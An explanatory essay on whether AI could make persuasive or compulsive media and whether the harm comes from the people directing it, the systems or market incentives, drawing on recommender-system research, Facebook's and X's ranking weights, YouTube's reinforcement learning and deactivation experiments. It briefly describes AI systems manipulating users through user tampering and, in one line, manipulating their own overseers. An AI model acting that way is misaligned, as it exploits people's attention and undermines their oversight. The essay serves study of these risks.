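# Could a superhuman AI make persuasive or compulsive media, and would the harm come from the machine or from the people directing it?

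## What is the question, and what do its terms mean?

Persuasive media is content that changes what people believe or do, by fair or unfair means. Compulsive media is content or design that people use more than they would want to on reflection. Both are far older than computers. Recommender systems, the software that chooses and orders what each user sees, are now used by billions of people, and newer AI models can write, speak and produce video. People who study these systems disagree about how strong such media could become. They also disagree about whether the harm comes from the people who set the goals, from what the systems learn in pursuing them, or from a market that nobody directs.

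A fifteen-year-old might open a video app at nine in the evening, meaning to watch for ten minutes, and not put the phone down until midnight. The app's software scores thousands of clips by how long it predicts she will watch, shows her the top one, records her reaction and scores again. The company has told its engineers to raise watch time. The next day she is tired and wishes she had stopped after ten minutes. Who or what did the harm? The managers chose watch time as the goal, but they did not decide that this girl should stay up until midnight. The software chose the clips, though nobody told it to keep her awake. Rival apps would have kept her watching if this one had not, and some people would say she is responsible herself.

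This question has two parts. The first, about capability, is whether a machine could make media that persuades people or holds their attention better than the best human writers, campaigners and producers can, which is what "superhuman" means here. The second, about origin, is where the harm starts when such media does harm. Answering one settles little about the other. If a swindler used a superhuman persuader to steal from pensioners, the theft would still be the swindler's idea. A crude ranking system, worse than any human editor at choosing material, could arrive at a harmful trick that no person chose. The AI researcher François Chollet's claim that the danger lies in the people who direct such systems is about origin, so it could be true or false at any level of capability.

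### Why anyone wants three hours of a teenager's evening

The economics of attention go back to Herbert Simon's *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971). Simon argued that information uses up the attention of whoever receives it, much as rabbits use up lettuce, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". *Economics of Information Overload Thoughts from Herb Simon* (2015), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, reprints the passage along with his remark that the recipient bears most of the cost of information. Simon used to ask friends to work out what their newspaper cost them, including the hours they spent reading it, and they were alarmed by the total but did not cancel their subscriptions.

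Simon also held, as a design rule, that an information system relieves the people around it only if it takes in more information than it puts out. A recommender could easily meet this condition, since it sifts millions of clips and shows a few. But whether it saves anyone's attention depends on its objective, the quantity that its makers build or train it to maximise. A recommender whose objective is for a viewer to find what she came for and leave would be the kind of filter Simon had in mind, while one that maximises watch time uses the same sifting to keep her watching.

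Advertising gives a service a reason to prefer watch time. A free service sells advertisers the chance to reach its viewers, and advertisers commonly pay for each showing or each click. Revenue is then roughly the number of viewers, times hours per viewer, times advertisements per hour, times the price of each. Suppose an app shows ten advertisements an hour at half a cent each. A person who watches for ten minutes brings in less than a cent, while a person who watches for three hours brings in fifteen cents. Across a hundred million viewers, that is the difference between about $0.8 million and $15 million a night. This is why the industry is interested in engagement, meaning measured behaviour such as clicks, watch time, comments and return visits. The same model is now spreading to AI chats. Many companies have begun to place sponsored content in them, according to the *International AI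 Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that more than a hundred experts worked on.

None of this makes advertising sinister in itself. Philosophers have argued about it for decades, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) covers both sides. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith called advertising "the manipulation of consumer desire". Michael Phillips, after reviewing a large body of empirical work, concluded that some advertising is manipulative but that its critics vastly overrate its power. The revenue formula shows a motive for holding attention, but how well anyone can act on that motive is an empirical question.

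### Persuasion, manipulation and compulsion

In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues reproduce, a person tells a chatbot that burning jet fuel could not have melted the steel of the World Trade Center. The chatbot agrees that the fuel burns below steel's melting point, but explains that steel does not have to melt to fail, because it loses about half its strength at 650 degrees Celsius. The researchers had instructed the model to reduce belief in conspiracy theories, so this was a deliberate attempt to change someone's mind, using an argument the person could check. It counts as persuasion in the broad sense, and nothing about it so far is objectionable.

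Influence can still be unfair when every statement is true. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about recent crashes. The crashes are real, but hearing about them leaves you with a false impression. This is manipulation, which means influence that bypasses a person's judgement without their full awareness or consent. Deception is one kind of manipulation, and the plane example shows that manipulation doesn't require lying.

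Carroll and colleagues distinguish persuasion, coercion and manipulation mainly by whether you know that someone is influencing you. If you know and assent, you have been persuaded. If you know and do not assent, you have been coerced. If you do not know, you have been manipulated. This scheme does not fit every case. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, yet many people would call the nagging manipulative. Theories that treat manipulation as trickery account for Iago, who fills Othello with false suspicions, but have difficulty explaining peer pressure. Theories that treat it as pressure can explain peer pressure but have difficulty with Iago. Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure covers more cases, but leaves open what the two have in common. Calling every appeal to feeling manipulative would be too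 broad, because a gruesome picture on a cigarette packet may tell smokers nothing new and still seem fair to show them. Philosophers have no agreed definition, and the wording above fits the central cases but will remain contestable in borderline ones.

Whether a feed counts as manipulative depends on how the term is defined. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of chatbots with concealed aims, defines AI manipulation as covert steering "toward an objective that is hidden from the user". The girl probably knows, in a general way, that the company behind her app wants her time, but she does not know which of her pauses and replays the ranking responded to. Carroll and colleagues think many AI systems may already count as covert because people understand so little of how they work, but they leave open whether the relevant ignorance is of the system's existence, its training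 or its method. The feed manipulated her all evening if ignorance of its method is enough, but not if its objective must also be hidden from her.

We can measure compulsion without settling that question, by comparing what people do with what they would want on reflection. Bengio and colleagues distinguish what people want in the moment from what they say they want after time to reflect. Carroll and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask users how many hours they would like to spend on Facebook over the coming month, and let the answers influence what the feed shows them. If someone answers ten hours and then spends forty, the thirty-hour gap is a rough measure of compulsion. Someone who spends forty and is glad of it on reflection shows no compulsion by this measure, even if a parent thinks the habit is bad. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a platform may have a direct financial interest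 in ignoring the answers, and that it would be wrong to honour some stated wishes.

Media can be compulsive without being persuasive or manipulative. A puzzle game can keep a player up twenty minutes past bedtime most nights without changing any beliefs or concealing anything about itself, and the harm may be negligible. But small harms can add up. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis of chatbots, describes people who stay on a platform when they do not want to. On any given day they lose little more than the chance to do the laundry, but over time the loss can come to years. Compulsion and manipulation sometimes occur together. Carroll and colleagues imagine a recommender that steers viewers into a very long video series, which they keep watching because they have already spent so many hours on it.

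According to the Conversable Economist extracts, Simon's father had a rule against signing anything in the presence of a salesman. This defence gives a person a night to find the flaw in the argument, so it works against persuaders who have to wait for an answer. It doesn't work against a feed that starts the next clip by itself, because the viewer has nothing to sign and no pause in which to reconsider.

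### Misuse, accident and structure

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) write that people working on AI risk commonly sorted harms by origin at the time, into misuse and accident. Misuse is people using AI unethically, most clearly with malice, as when someone fakes a video to disrupt an election. Accident is harm from a system that behaves in ways nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories cover only the last step in a causal chain. They added a structural perspective, which covers how a technology shapes incentives and how incentives shape the technology. They suggest that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope had become so steep than what set it off.

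Their best example is the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in early 2018. Commentators at first blamed brittle computer vision, which would make it an accident. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the collision, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. The crash involved a technical system, a human decision to run a risk, and incentives that encouraged that decision, so better computer vision would not have fixed the problem.

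Zwetsloot and Dafoe also suggest identifying structural cases by imagining a change in one party's behaviour. If a kinder user or a more careful engineer would have removed most of the danger, an individual explanation is enough. If the risk would have stayed about the same, the cause lies in the situation.

The scheme has critics. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a LessWrong forum post about existential risks, one commenter places negligence between accident and misuse, because nobody intended the harm but somebody should have prevented it. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah adds that calling something an accident need not excuse anyone, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thinks "structural" is the word that suggests no particular person or organisation was at fault. His concern applies to feeds,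 where a company may be tempted to blame the market for what it did. Later schemes use finer categories. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, separates misuse, misalignment (a system pursuing ends its developers did not intend), mistakes and structural risks. It acknowledges that the structural group is much the largest and that each risk in it often needs its own remedy.

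Bengio and colleagues sort AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They put manipulation under malicious use, but it turns up under all three. Under malicious use, they separate deliberate manipulation, such as using AI-generated content to extract money or spread extremist views, from harms that nobody intends, such as dependence on AI. Several studies have found that products which developers optimised for engagement, including some companion chatbots, can foster psychological dependence. The report returns to dependence under systemic risks, in a chapter on human autonomy, where it cites an OpenAI finding that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment. That would be about a million of the 700 million weekly users the report counts. The report also mentions AI systems that might manipulate their own overseers, which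 belongs with malfunctions.

An "unintentional" harm may still be foreseen. A developer who optimises a companion app for engagement intends the engagement but may not intend users to become dependent on the app. Whether the developer foresaw that dependence often determines who should answer for it.

### Three tests

Given these objections, we can distinguish three possible sources of harm. Human misuse is harm that arises because people choose a harmful goal or knowingly accept the harm that a goal causes, so it covers indifferent people as well as malicious ones. Machine-originated harm comes from means or goals that the system arrived at in training or use and that no person chose. Structural harm comes from incentives and competition among many actors, none of whom intends or controls it. To tell which source is involved in a given case, one can ask who chose the objective, who or what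 found the harmful means, and who knew about the harm and could have stopped it.

The objective is usually the easiest part to trace, because people set it and company documents may show who they were. But choosing to maximize watch time doesn't by itself mean choosing to make viewers lose sleep, so identifying who set the objective doesn't settle where the harm came from.

The means are harder to define. Designers create some by hand, such as subscriptions that are easy to start and hard to cancel, and training can produce others. Carroll and colleagues say that a system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour would increase its reward during training. They stress that the system may still never act on the incentive, because it lacks the data or capacity. Stronger evidence would come from changing how the system's actions affect people and finding that its behaviour adapts to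 keep its influence over them. They call this pattern of planning "intent", without making any claim about minds. Outsiders can rarely run this test because most large platforms keep their systems closed.

The last question is about both knowledge and power, which different people often hold. A junior engineer may see the harm but have no authority to stop it, while the chief executive who could stop it may never see the data. *Manipulation and the AI Act* observes that one can attribute intention to an AI system based on its designers, its product or its users, or set intention aside and ask whether the harm was foreseeable, as negligence law does. Carroll and colleagues hold that designers stay responsible for building safe systems even when those systems behave unpredictably. This is a claim about duty, so it can hold even when no designer chose the means by which a system caused harm.

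Suppose the managers in the girl's case chose watch time as the objective after reading an internal study that linked late-night use to lost sleep. Their choice of objective counts as human misuse, because they knew about the risk to sleep and accepted it. Suppose also that the software had learned that clips about friends falling out, shown after ten o'clock, kept her watching. No employee wrote that rule or knew of it, so the means count as machine-originated harm. The managers had also considered a night-time limit but dropped it because they expected users to move to a rival app without one. If they were right, she would have been awake at midnight anyway, and no single company could have prevented that.

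All three answers are correct, and each depends on different facts. If the study had never reached the managers, the charge against them would be negligence rather than misuse. If an engineer had written the rule about quarrelling friends, the machine would no longer be a source of the harm. If a law had imposed the same limit on every app, or if the managers had been wrong about where their users would go, the structural defence would fail and the managers would have to explain their own decision.

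## How does a feed learn to hold attention?

When someone opens a video app, its recommender has to quickly pick a few clips from many millions. Large systems commonly do this in two stages, because ranking models are often too slow to run on a whole catalogue, as Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, a paper from the Russian internet company VK. A fast retrieval stage gathers plausible candidates, and a slower model ranks them.

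Retrieval relies heavily on other people's behaviour. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) describes a widely used method in which the system represents every user and every item as a list of numbers. When one user watches a clip, the system predicts how users with similar lists would respond to it. If a thousand girls with similar viewing histories stay to the end of a clip about friends falling out, the clip becomes a candidate for the next girl like them, even if nobody has labelled its subject. Viewing records don't purely reflect taste, however. Of 100 users surveyed for the paper, 32 had deliberately engaged with something, or avoided engaging with it, to influence what other people saw.

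The second stage predicts what this particular user would do with each candidate. X, formerly Twitter, is a useful current example because it publishes much of its code. According to xAI's *x algorithm*, the description that accompanies the code, the "For You" feed draws on posts from accounts the user follows and on posts that a retrieval model finds elsewhere. A model adapted from xAI's Grok then estimates the probability of each kind of engagement with each post. The final score is a weighted combination of those estimates:

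score = sum of (weight × predicted probability)

A user might have a 0.10 chance of liking post A and a 0.01 chance of commenting on it. For post B, the chances might be 0.04 and 0.06. If likes and comments both have a weight of 1, A ranks first, with a score of 0.11 to B's 0.10. If the comment weight is 15 instead, A scores 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25 and B scores 0.04 + 0.90 = 0.94, so B ranks first. With the like weight still at 1, any comment weight above 1.2 puts B first.

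Both rankings use the same predictions, and only the weight has changed. A person chose the weight of 15, and could have done so without ever seeing post B. The model learned to predict which posts provoke comments, and it may have used patterns that no employee would have approved as a rule, such as a sneer in the first line.

The system then shows the winning post, logs the response and uses the log to train the next version of the model. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) reports that new events at YouTube entered training within 24 hours. Such a log is biased because it holds reactions only to what earlier versions showed. The paper illustrates this with ten imaginary items worth 1 to 10 points, and an old system that showed the worst item most often. By the paper's formula, a new model trained on that log without correcting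 for this bias would pick the ten-point item about 4.5% of the time, as often as the one-point item.

The correction multiplies each logged event by the new model's chance of choosing that item, divided by the old system's chance. A success with an item the old system rarely showed then counts for more, and the model settles on the best item. YouTube also, in effect, experimented on its viewers by drawing some recommendations at random from the likelier candidates, to learn how people responded to videos it would otherwise have passed over.

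### What is a comment worth?

Facebook's 2018 overhaul of its News Feed is an unusually well-documented case of a company changing the weights in its ranking system. Mark Zuckerberg said the feed would favour interaction with friends and family over passive viewing, for the sake of users' well-being, and that he expected people to spend less time on the site. Internal documents reviewed by Hagey and Horwitz (2021) in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation, show another motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

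The new measure, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and thirty for a significant comment, message or reshare. Multipliers then adjusted the score for how closely the people were connected. In an internal note from December 2017 that CNN Business obtained, the writer recalled that staff had little more than a month to work out how to use "rigorous research and science" to weigh a like against a comment. Facebook replied that it had drawn on a significant amount of research and tested several versions before launch.

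According to Nieman Lab (2021), Facebook gave a reaction five points because it reasoned that choosing an emoji took an extra step and so signalled a stronger emotional impression than a like. One of the emojis was an angry face. A staff member warned that the weighting could fill feeds with more controversial posts than agreeable ones, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*.

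The change did much of what Facebook wanted for engagement. Time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved in tests that August. In surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse.

People who depended on Facebook for an audience noticed what it now rewarded. Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, wrote to the company about a BuzzFeed post on things white people are guilty of saying. The post had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. If all those comments had counted as significant, they would have earned as many points as 480,000 likes, before any multipliers. Peretti said his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". One Polish party's social media team told Facebook's researchers that the share of its posts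 that were negative had risen from half to 80% because of the change. The feed's hold on attention therefore came only partly from the ranking model, which promoted posts that drew comments. Publishers and politicians also worked out how to write more of them.

Some of these witnesses had their own reasons to blame Facebook. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of 2018, and a party that attacks its opponents may prefer to blame an algorithm. Facebook pointed out that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed. The company's own tests are better evidence. Its data scientists examined a part of the ranking formula that raised a post's rank if people further down a chain of reshares seemed likely to comment on it or share it. In early tests, reducing the weight of that part for posts about civic matters and health reduced the spread of false content, and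 Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020.

The team then proposed extending it. According to a memo by the team's leader, Anna Stepanov, Zuckerberg was open to a test, but the company would not launch the change "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". By then he had his staff's findings, which he did not have when he chose the objective in 2018.

Facebook no longer uses the 2018 weights. It eventually cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, according to Input's *Facebook weighed emoji reactions much heavier than a 'Like'*. In 2021, it said it was expanding tests that gave less emphasis to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

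Twitter published its ranking formula in 2023. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan called this a first for a major platform. At release, a like was worth half a retweet, a reply was worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author answered was worth 75, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. On those figures, a 1% chance of a reply counted for as much as a 54% chance of a like. Some weights were negative, such as roughly −369 for a predicted report to the moderators, according to helloai's *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*.

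Narayanan pointed out that outsiders couldn't use the release to rerun the ranking and find out why a tweet had spread. Twitter kept the weights in a separate file because it changed them often, and it withheld the trained models to protect users' privacy. He thought it was good that the formula seemed to ignore how long a user paused over a tweet, since people pause over plenty of trash that they would never like or share.

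PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that X released new code on January 20, 2026, after Elon Musk had promised a release every four weeks. Another release followed on May 15. The 2023 system used hundreds of features that engineers designed by hand, while helloai describes the new one as essentially a single large model with some supporting code. Engineers still decide how much a reply counts, but training now determines more of which clues predict a reply, so people can set the goal while knowing less about how the system reaches it. The system may now count pauses too. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose reading of the code is unconfirmed, says each predicted second spent on a post gets a small positive weight.

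### From clicks to hours

YouTube used to recommend videos to maximize views, which rewarded exaggerated titles and salacious thumbnails whether or not anyone stayed to watch. In March 2012, its engineers began giving more weight to watch time, according to The New York Times' *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (2019). Daily views fell by about 20% in one day, and the engineering director Cristos Goodrow later told Business Insider that the drop had distressed staff.

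YouTube (2012) defended the change that September in a post called *Why We Focus on Watch Time*. It said the new suggestions favoured videos that would lengthen viewing "not only on the next view, but also successive views thereafter". YouTube argued that more watching was a sign of happier viewers and gave creators more chances to earn revenue. Counting clicks did have a real defect, since a misleading thumbnail can win a click for a video that disappoints, but relying on watch time meant assuming that someone who watches for longer is better off.

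In 2015, AI researchers at Google Brain began rebuilding YouTube's recommender around neural networks. They later added reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), as Chen and colleagues describe. The New York Times called the system "a kind of long-term addiction machine" and quoted its lead researcher, Minmin Chen, who told a conference in 2019, "We can really lead the users toward a different state". YouTube confirmed that it used reinforcement learning but said it did so to make recommendations more accurate by correcting a bias towards popular videos. It also disputed Chen's claim that this had been its most successful launch in two years.

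The technical paper describes a more modest system than the newspaper's phrase suggests. The "long term" reward covered 4 to 10 hours. The model was only one of many systems that nominated videos, and a separate ranking model determined what viewers saw. The largest gain in watch time in the live tests was 0.85%, which is about thirty seconds a day for someone who watches an hour, but enough across YouTube's whole audience to carry a great deal of advertising.

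The paper also reports that after the correction for bias in the log, watch time did not change significantly but people viewed 0.53% more videos. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that users were "getting more enjoyment". They might have been, but people also view more videos when they are restless and can't find anything good.

### The next clip or the next month

Suppose the girl's app can show her one of two clips. The first will probably hold her for three minutes, after which she tends to browse for two more and leave. The second will hold her for only two minutes but usually leads her into a series that keeps her for another ten. A system that maximises the next response shows the first clip because she watches it for longer, while one that maximises the whole session shows the second because she stays for twelve minutes in total instead of five.

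A system that maximises her watch time over several weeks has a reason to influence what she does tomorrow as well as what she clicks now. If late nights make her more likely to delete the app, the system could gain by showing her something dull at ten o'clock so that she goes to bed. It could also gain by making the app a nightly habit, or by shifting her tastes towards whatever holds her longest, a strategy called user tampering. Maximising watch time over a longer period can therefore help or harm her.

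Reinforcement learning usually handles the future by discounting it. With a discount factor γ, the system maximises

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the present item, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. In Matveev and colleagues' music recommender, a like earns 1 point, listening to a track earns up to 0.1, and γ is 0.9. A like ten tracks from now is therefore worth about a third of a like now. With γ at zero, only the next response would count.

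Learning from delayed effects is difficult. If the girl comes back on Thursday, she may have seen hundreds of clips since Monday, and the system has to work out which of them brought her back. The correction for old logs also becomes unstable, because the ratios multiply. If the new model is twice as likely as the old one to choose each of twenty clips in a row, that evening's record gets a weight of 2²⁰, or about a million, and outweighs thousands of others. To avoid this, Chen and colleagues kept only the ratio for the current item and capped it at about 20. Matveev and colleagues keep the ratios for several steps, and they estimate that their system earns more reward per session than models trained only to predict the next item. But they tested it on a public dataset with a model that simulated listeners' reactions, so nobody yet knows how it would do with real listeners.

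Recommenders may rank for the long term less often than people think. Matveev and colleagues say that they typically optimise immediate signals such as clicks. In their view, even OneRec and OxygenREC, two deployed systems that use reinforcement learning, learn to match an existing ranking model rather than to maximise long-term reward.

A company can also optimize for what users do over weeks without such an algorithm. Its managers can compare two versions of the feed and keep the one that brings more people back. Facebook did something close to this in 2018, when it judged its new weights partly by the number of daily users. Managers who choose this way are selecting for habit, even if each version of the model is optimized only for the next click.

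### Why more use can mean less benefit

YouTube's inference that longer viewing means happier viewers relies on what economists call revealed preference, the idea that people's choices show what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) examines what happens when that idea fails. It compares a platform to a party host who kindly refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it, though the guest may have been hoping somebody would take the bowl away. Refilling the bowl would have been fine if it had held salad.

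In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. Each item appeals to the impulsive self with probability p. If it does, the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to leave. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and in the model its judgement counts as what the user really wants.

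The reflective self gets an average value v from each item while it is still interested, and gives up W, the value of whatever else it could have done with the time. After each item it stays interested with probability q. A visit therefore has two phases. The first lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average and brings a net benefit of v − W per item. In the second, the reflective self has had enough but impulse carries the user on for another p/(1 − p) items, each of which costs W and brings nothing. Adding the phases gives

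items consumed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness". A higher p increases the first quantity and reduces the second. To see how far the two can diverge, suppose we invent the values v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9, so the reflective self wants ten items on average.

| Moreishness (p) | Items consumed per visit | Net benefit per visit |
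|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| above 10/11 | 0 | 0 |

If a platform raised p step by step, use would nearly double while the benefit to the user almost disappeared. Past 10/11, a visit would leave her worse off, so the reflective self would stop opening the app, and use would drop from about twenty items to none. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting that maximises use leaves the user with exactly zero benefit. They suggest this is why people sometimes quit "cold turkey", and why those who do are often among the heaviest users.

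Now suppose the platform had instead made its content interesting for longer, with no pull on impulse. If p is 0 and q rises to about 0.947, the user again consumes 19 items, but her benefit is 19 instead of 1. The platform can see how many items she consumes but not how much she benefits, so an experiment that measured only session length would produce the same result for both changes. Return visits wouldn't distinguish the two changes either, because in the model she keeps coming back as long as her benefit is above zero.

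Moreishness isn't always bad. A cliffhanger can keep someone watching and also be what she enjoys about the series. If value rises with moreishness in the example above, from 2 at p = 0 towards 2.4 as p approaches 1, the net benefit climbs from 10 to a peak of 11 at p = 0.5 and then falls, so a platform that banned everything moreish would lose some of the benefit. Maximising use would still put p at about 0.93, where her net benefit is zero.

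Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform's managers want only to make users happy but misread their behaviour, so replacing bad managers with kind ones would not by itself solve the problem. Such an honest mistake is negligence at most, until the managers learn that people can use the platform more without benefiting more.

The model shows that use and benefit can diverge, but it doesn't measure how often they do on any real platform. It also assumes that the user correctly estimates what a visit will be worth, so her average benefit never falls below zero. Someone who wrongly tells herself every night that she will watch for only ten minutes could average less than zero. The model also leaves out how past use can change later wants, which Kleinberg and colleagues note is part of formal models of addiction.

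A platform needs information from outside the session to find out whether it is serving a user's impulses or their considered preferences. One example is the surveys in which Facebook's users complained about their feeds.

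## How strong is the pull of today's feeds, and whom does it harm?

Offering people a way to use their apps less, and seeing whether they take it, is a better test of compulsion than counting complaints, because people complain about plenty of habits they would never give up. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports such a test, run in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults recruited through ads on Facebook and Instagram. Each participant installed an app that recorded their phone time. The researchers tracked Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, all of which participants found especially tempting.

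The three economists define addiction as a combination of habit formation, where using an app today makes you want it more tomorrow, and a self-control problem, where you use it more today than you would have chosen in advance. Either can occur without the other. Someone who practises the piano every evening has a habit and is glad of it, while someone who overeats once a year at a wedding has a lapse of self-control but no habit. The experiment therefore had to test for each separately.

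To test for habit, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, the group still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that, which suggests that money wasn't the only thing that had held them back. The payment also gives a rough measure of how strong the pull is. People gave up almost an hour a day for about $2.30, which is a small sum for something that critics compare to cigarettes.

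To test for self-control problems, the researchers let another random group set daily limits on each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, so people had to decide in advance. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78% set ones that constrained their use and kept them through the final weeks. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. Someone with no self-control problem would have no reason to give up money for such limits, but participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep them for three more weeks.

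Participants understood their habits better than they acted on them. They knew three weeks ahead that the bonus was coming, and they correctly predicted that it would have a lasting effect. Cutting down early would have made the paid weeks easier, but their early cut was at most about 12% of the cut that the economists' model predicts for people who take their own habits into account. The control group also kept underestimating its future app use by about 4%, even after the researchers reminded people of their recent use.

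The best-known result is that self-control problems account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The researchers measured only 22 of those minutes directly, through the limits. The other 26 come from their model, in which extra use today strengthens the habit and so increases use tomorrow. One objection is that the effect of the limits should then have grown over the twelve weeks as people's habits weakened, but it shrank slightly. The researchers say the decline is consistent with some loss of motivation. Within their model, 48 minutes is a cautious figure because they assumed that the limits removed the whole self-control problem. Most of the other assumptions they tried gave larger effects.

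The 22-minute figure is firmer, but it comes from volunteers who followed survey instructions to set limits at the level of use they considered ideal. The researchers expect that offering the feature without this guidance would have had a smaller effect. Neither figure isolates a recommender's effect, since someone might reopen Instagram to see whether a friend has replied, and the total includes time in web browsers.

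### Paid to leave

To find out whether the apps also make people unhappy, researchers have paid users to leave them. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such experiment, which Meta's researchers and unpaid academics carried out together before the 2020 US election. The academics had the final say over the analysis. The experiment included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. They offered the rest $25 to stay off for the first week only, so that both groups experienced leaving.

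People who left Facebook scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. For Instagram the gain was 0.041, which did not meet the researchers' threshold for significance after they adjusted for the many outcomes they had tested. Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve wellbeing by an average of 0.27 standard deviations, so leaving Facebook had a little over a fifth of that effect. A later experiment in France, *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, found a similar benefit, and pooling the Facebook studies gives an average of 0.05.

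These numbers are small partly because people switched to other apps. Leaving Facebook cut people's use of it by 37 minutes a day but cut their total app use by only 9 minutes. Leaving Instagram freed 20 minutes a day, all of which went to other apps. The experiment therefore compared Facebook and Instagram with alternatives such as TikTok, YouTube and browsers, and hardly tested the effect of less screen time. If the other apps do similar harm, the experiment understates the combined harm of feeds.

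The same participants also answered questions about politics. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues found in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024) that leaving either platform had effects close to zero on polarisation, trust in the election and turnout. Leaving reduced political participation by 0.167 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.090 for Instagram, mostly because people posted less about politics and signed fewer petitions online. Those who left Facebook knew less about recent news and may have believed fewer false stories, though the second result was not statistically significant.

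A 2018 experiment found that leaving Facebook reduced an overall index of polarisation. Allcott and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because people encounter politics from so many sources during a presidential election that removing one changes little.

Here too, people used the platforms less even after the payments ended. From the election until the end of December, people who had left Facebook spent 23% less time on it than the control group, and people who had left Instagram spent 15% less. This looks like a weakened habit, but some participants may have reconsidered how much they wanted to use the platforms. Those who left Facebook also came to trust political information from it slightly less.

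### Ranking by prediction or by the clock

Paying people to leave a platform can't isolate the effect of its ranking, because they also lose access to friends, photographs and birthday reminders. During the same election, Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, replaced only the ranking, moving consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed, which puts the newest posts first. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change.

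The drop in time spent shows that ranking holds people's attention, but not that their use is compulsive, since people without a compulsion would also leave a feed sooner if it got worse.

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, another team kept the ranked feed but cut what 23,377 users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. Those users saw more from the other side and less uncivil language. The researchers had chosen eight attitudes to measure in advance, including polarisation and belief in false claims, and none changed measurably.

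*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) complicated the earlier impression that feeds could take people's time without affecting their politics. The team ran the experiment in both directions. They did not need X's cooperation because in 2023 the platform let users choose between a chronological feed and a ranked one. They randomly assigned users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the final survey.

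Around three-quarters of the participants already used the ranked feed. Moving to the chronological feed did not change their opinions, much as in the Meta study. But among the 1,206 who had started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one became more engaged and more conservative on several issues. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican policy priorities, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Their party allegiance, feelings about the two parties and wellbeing did not change.

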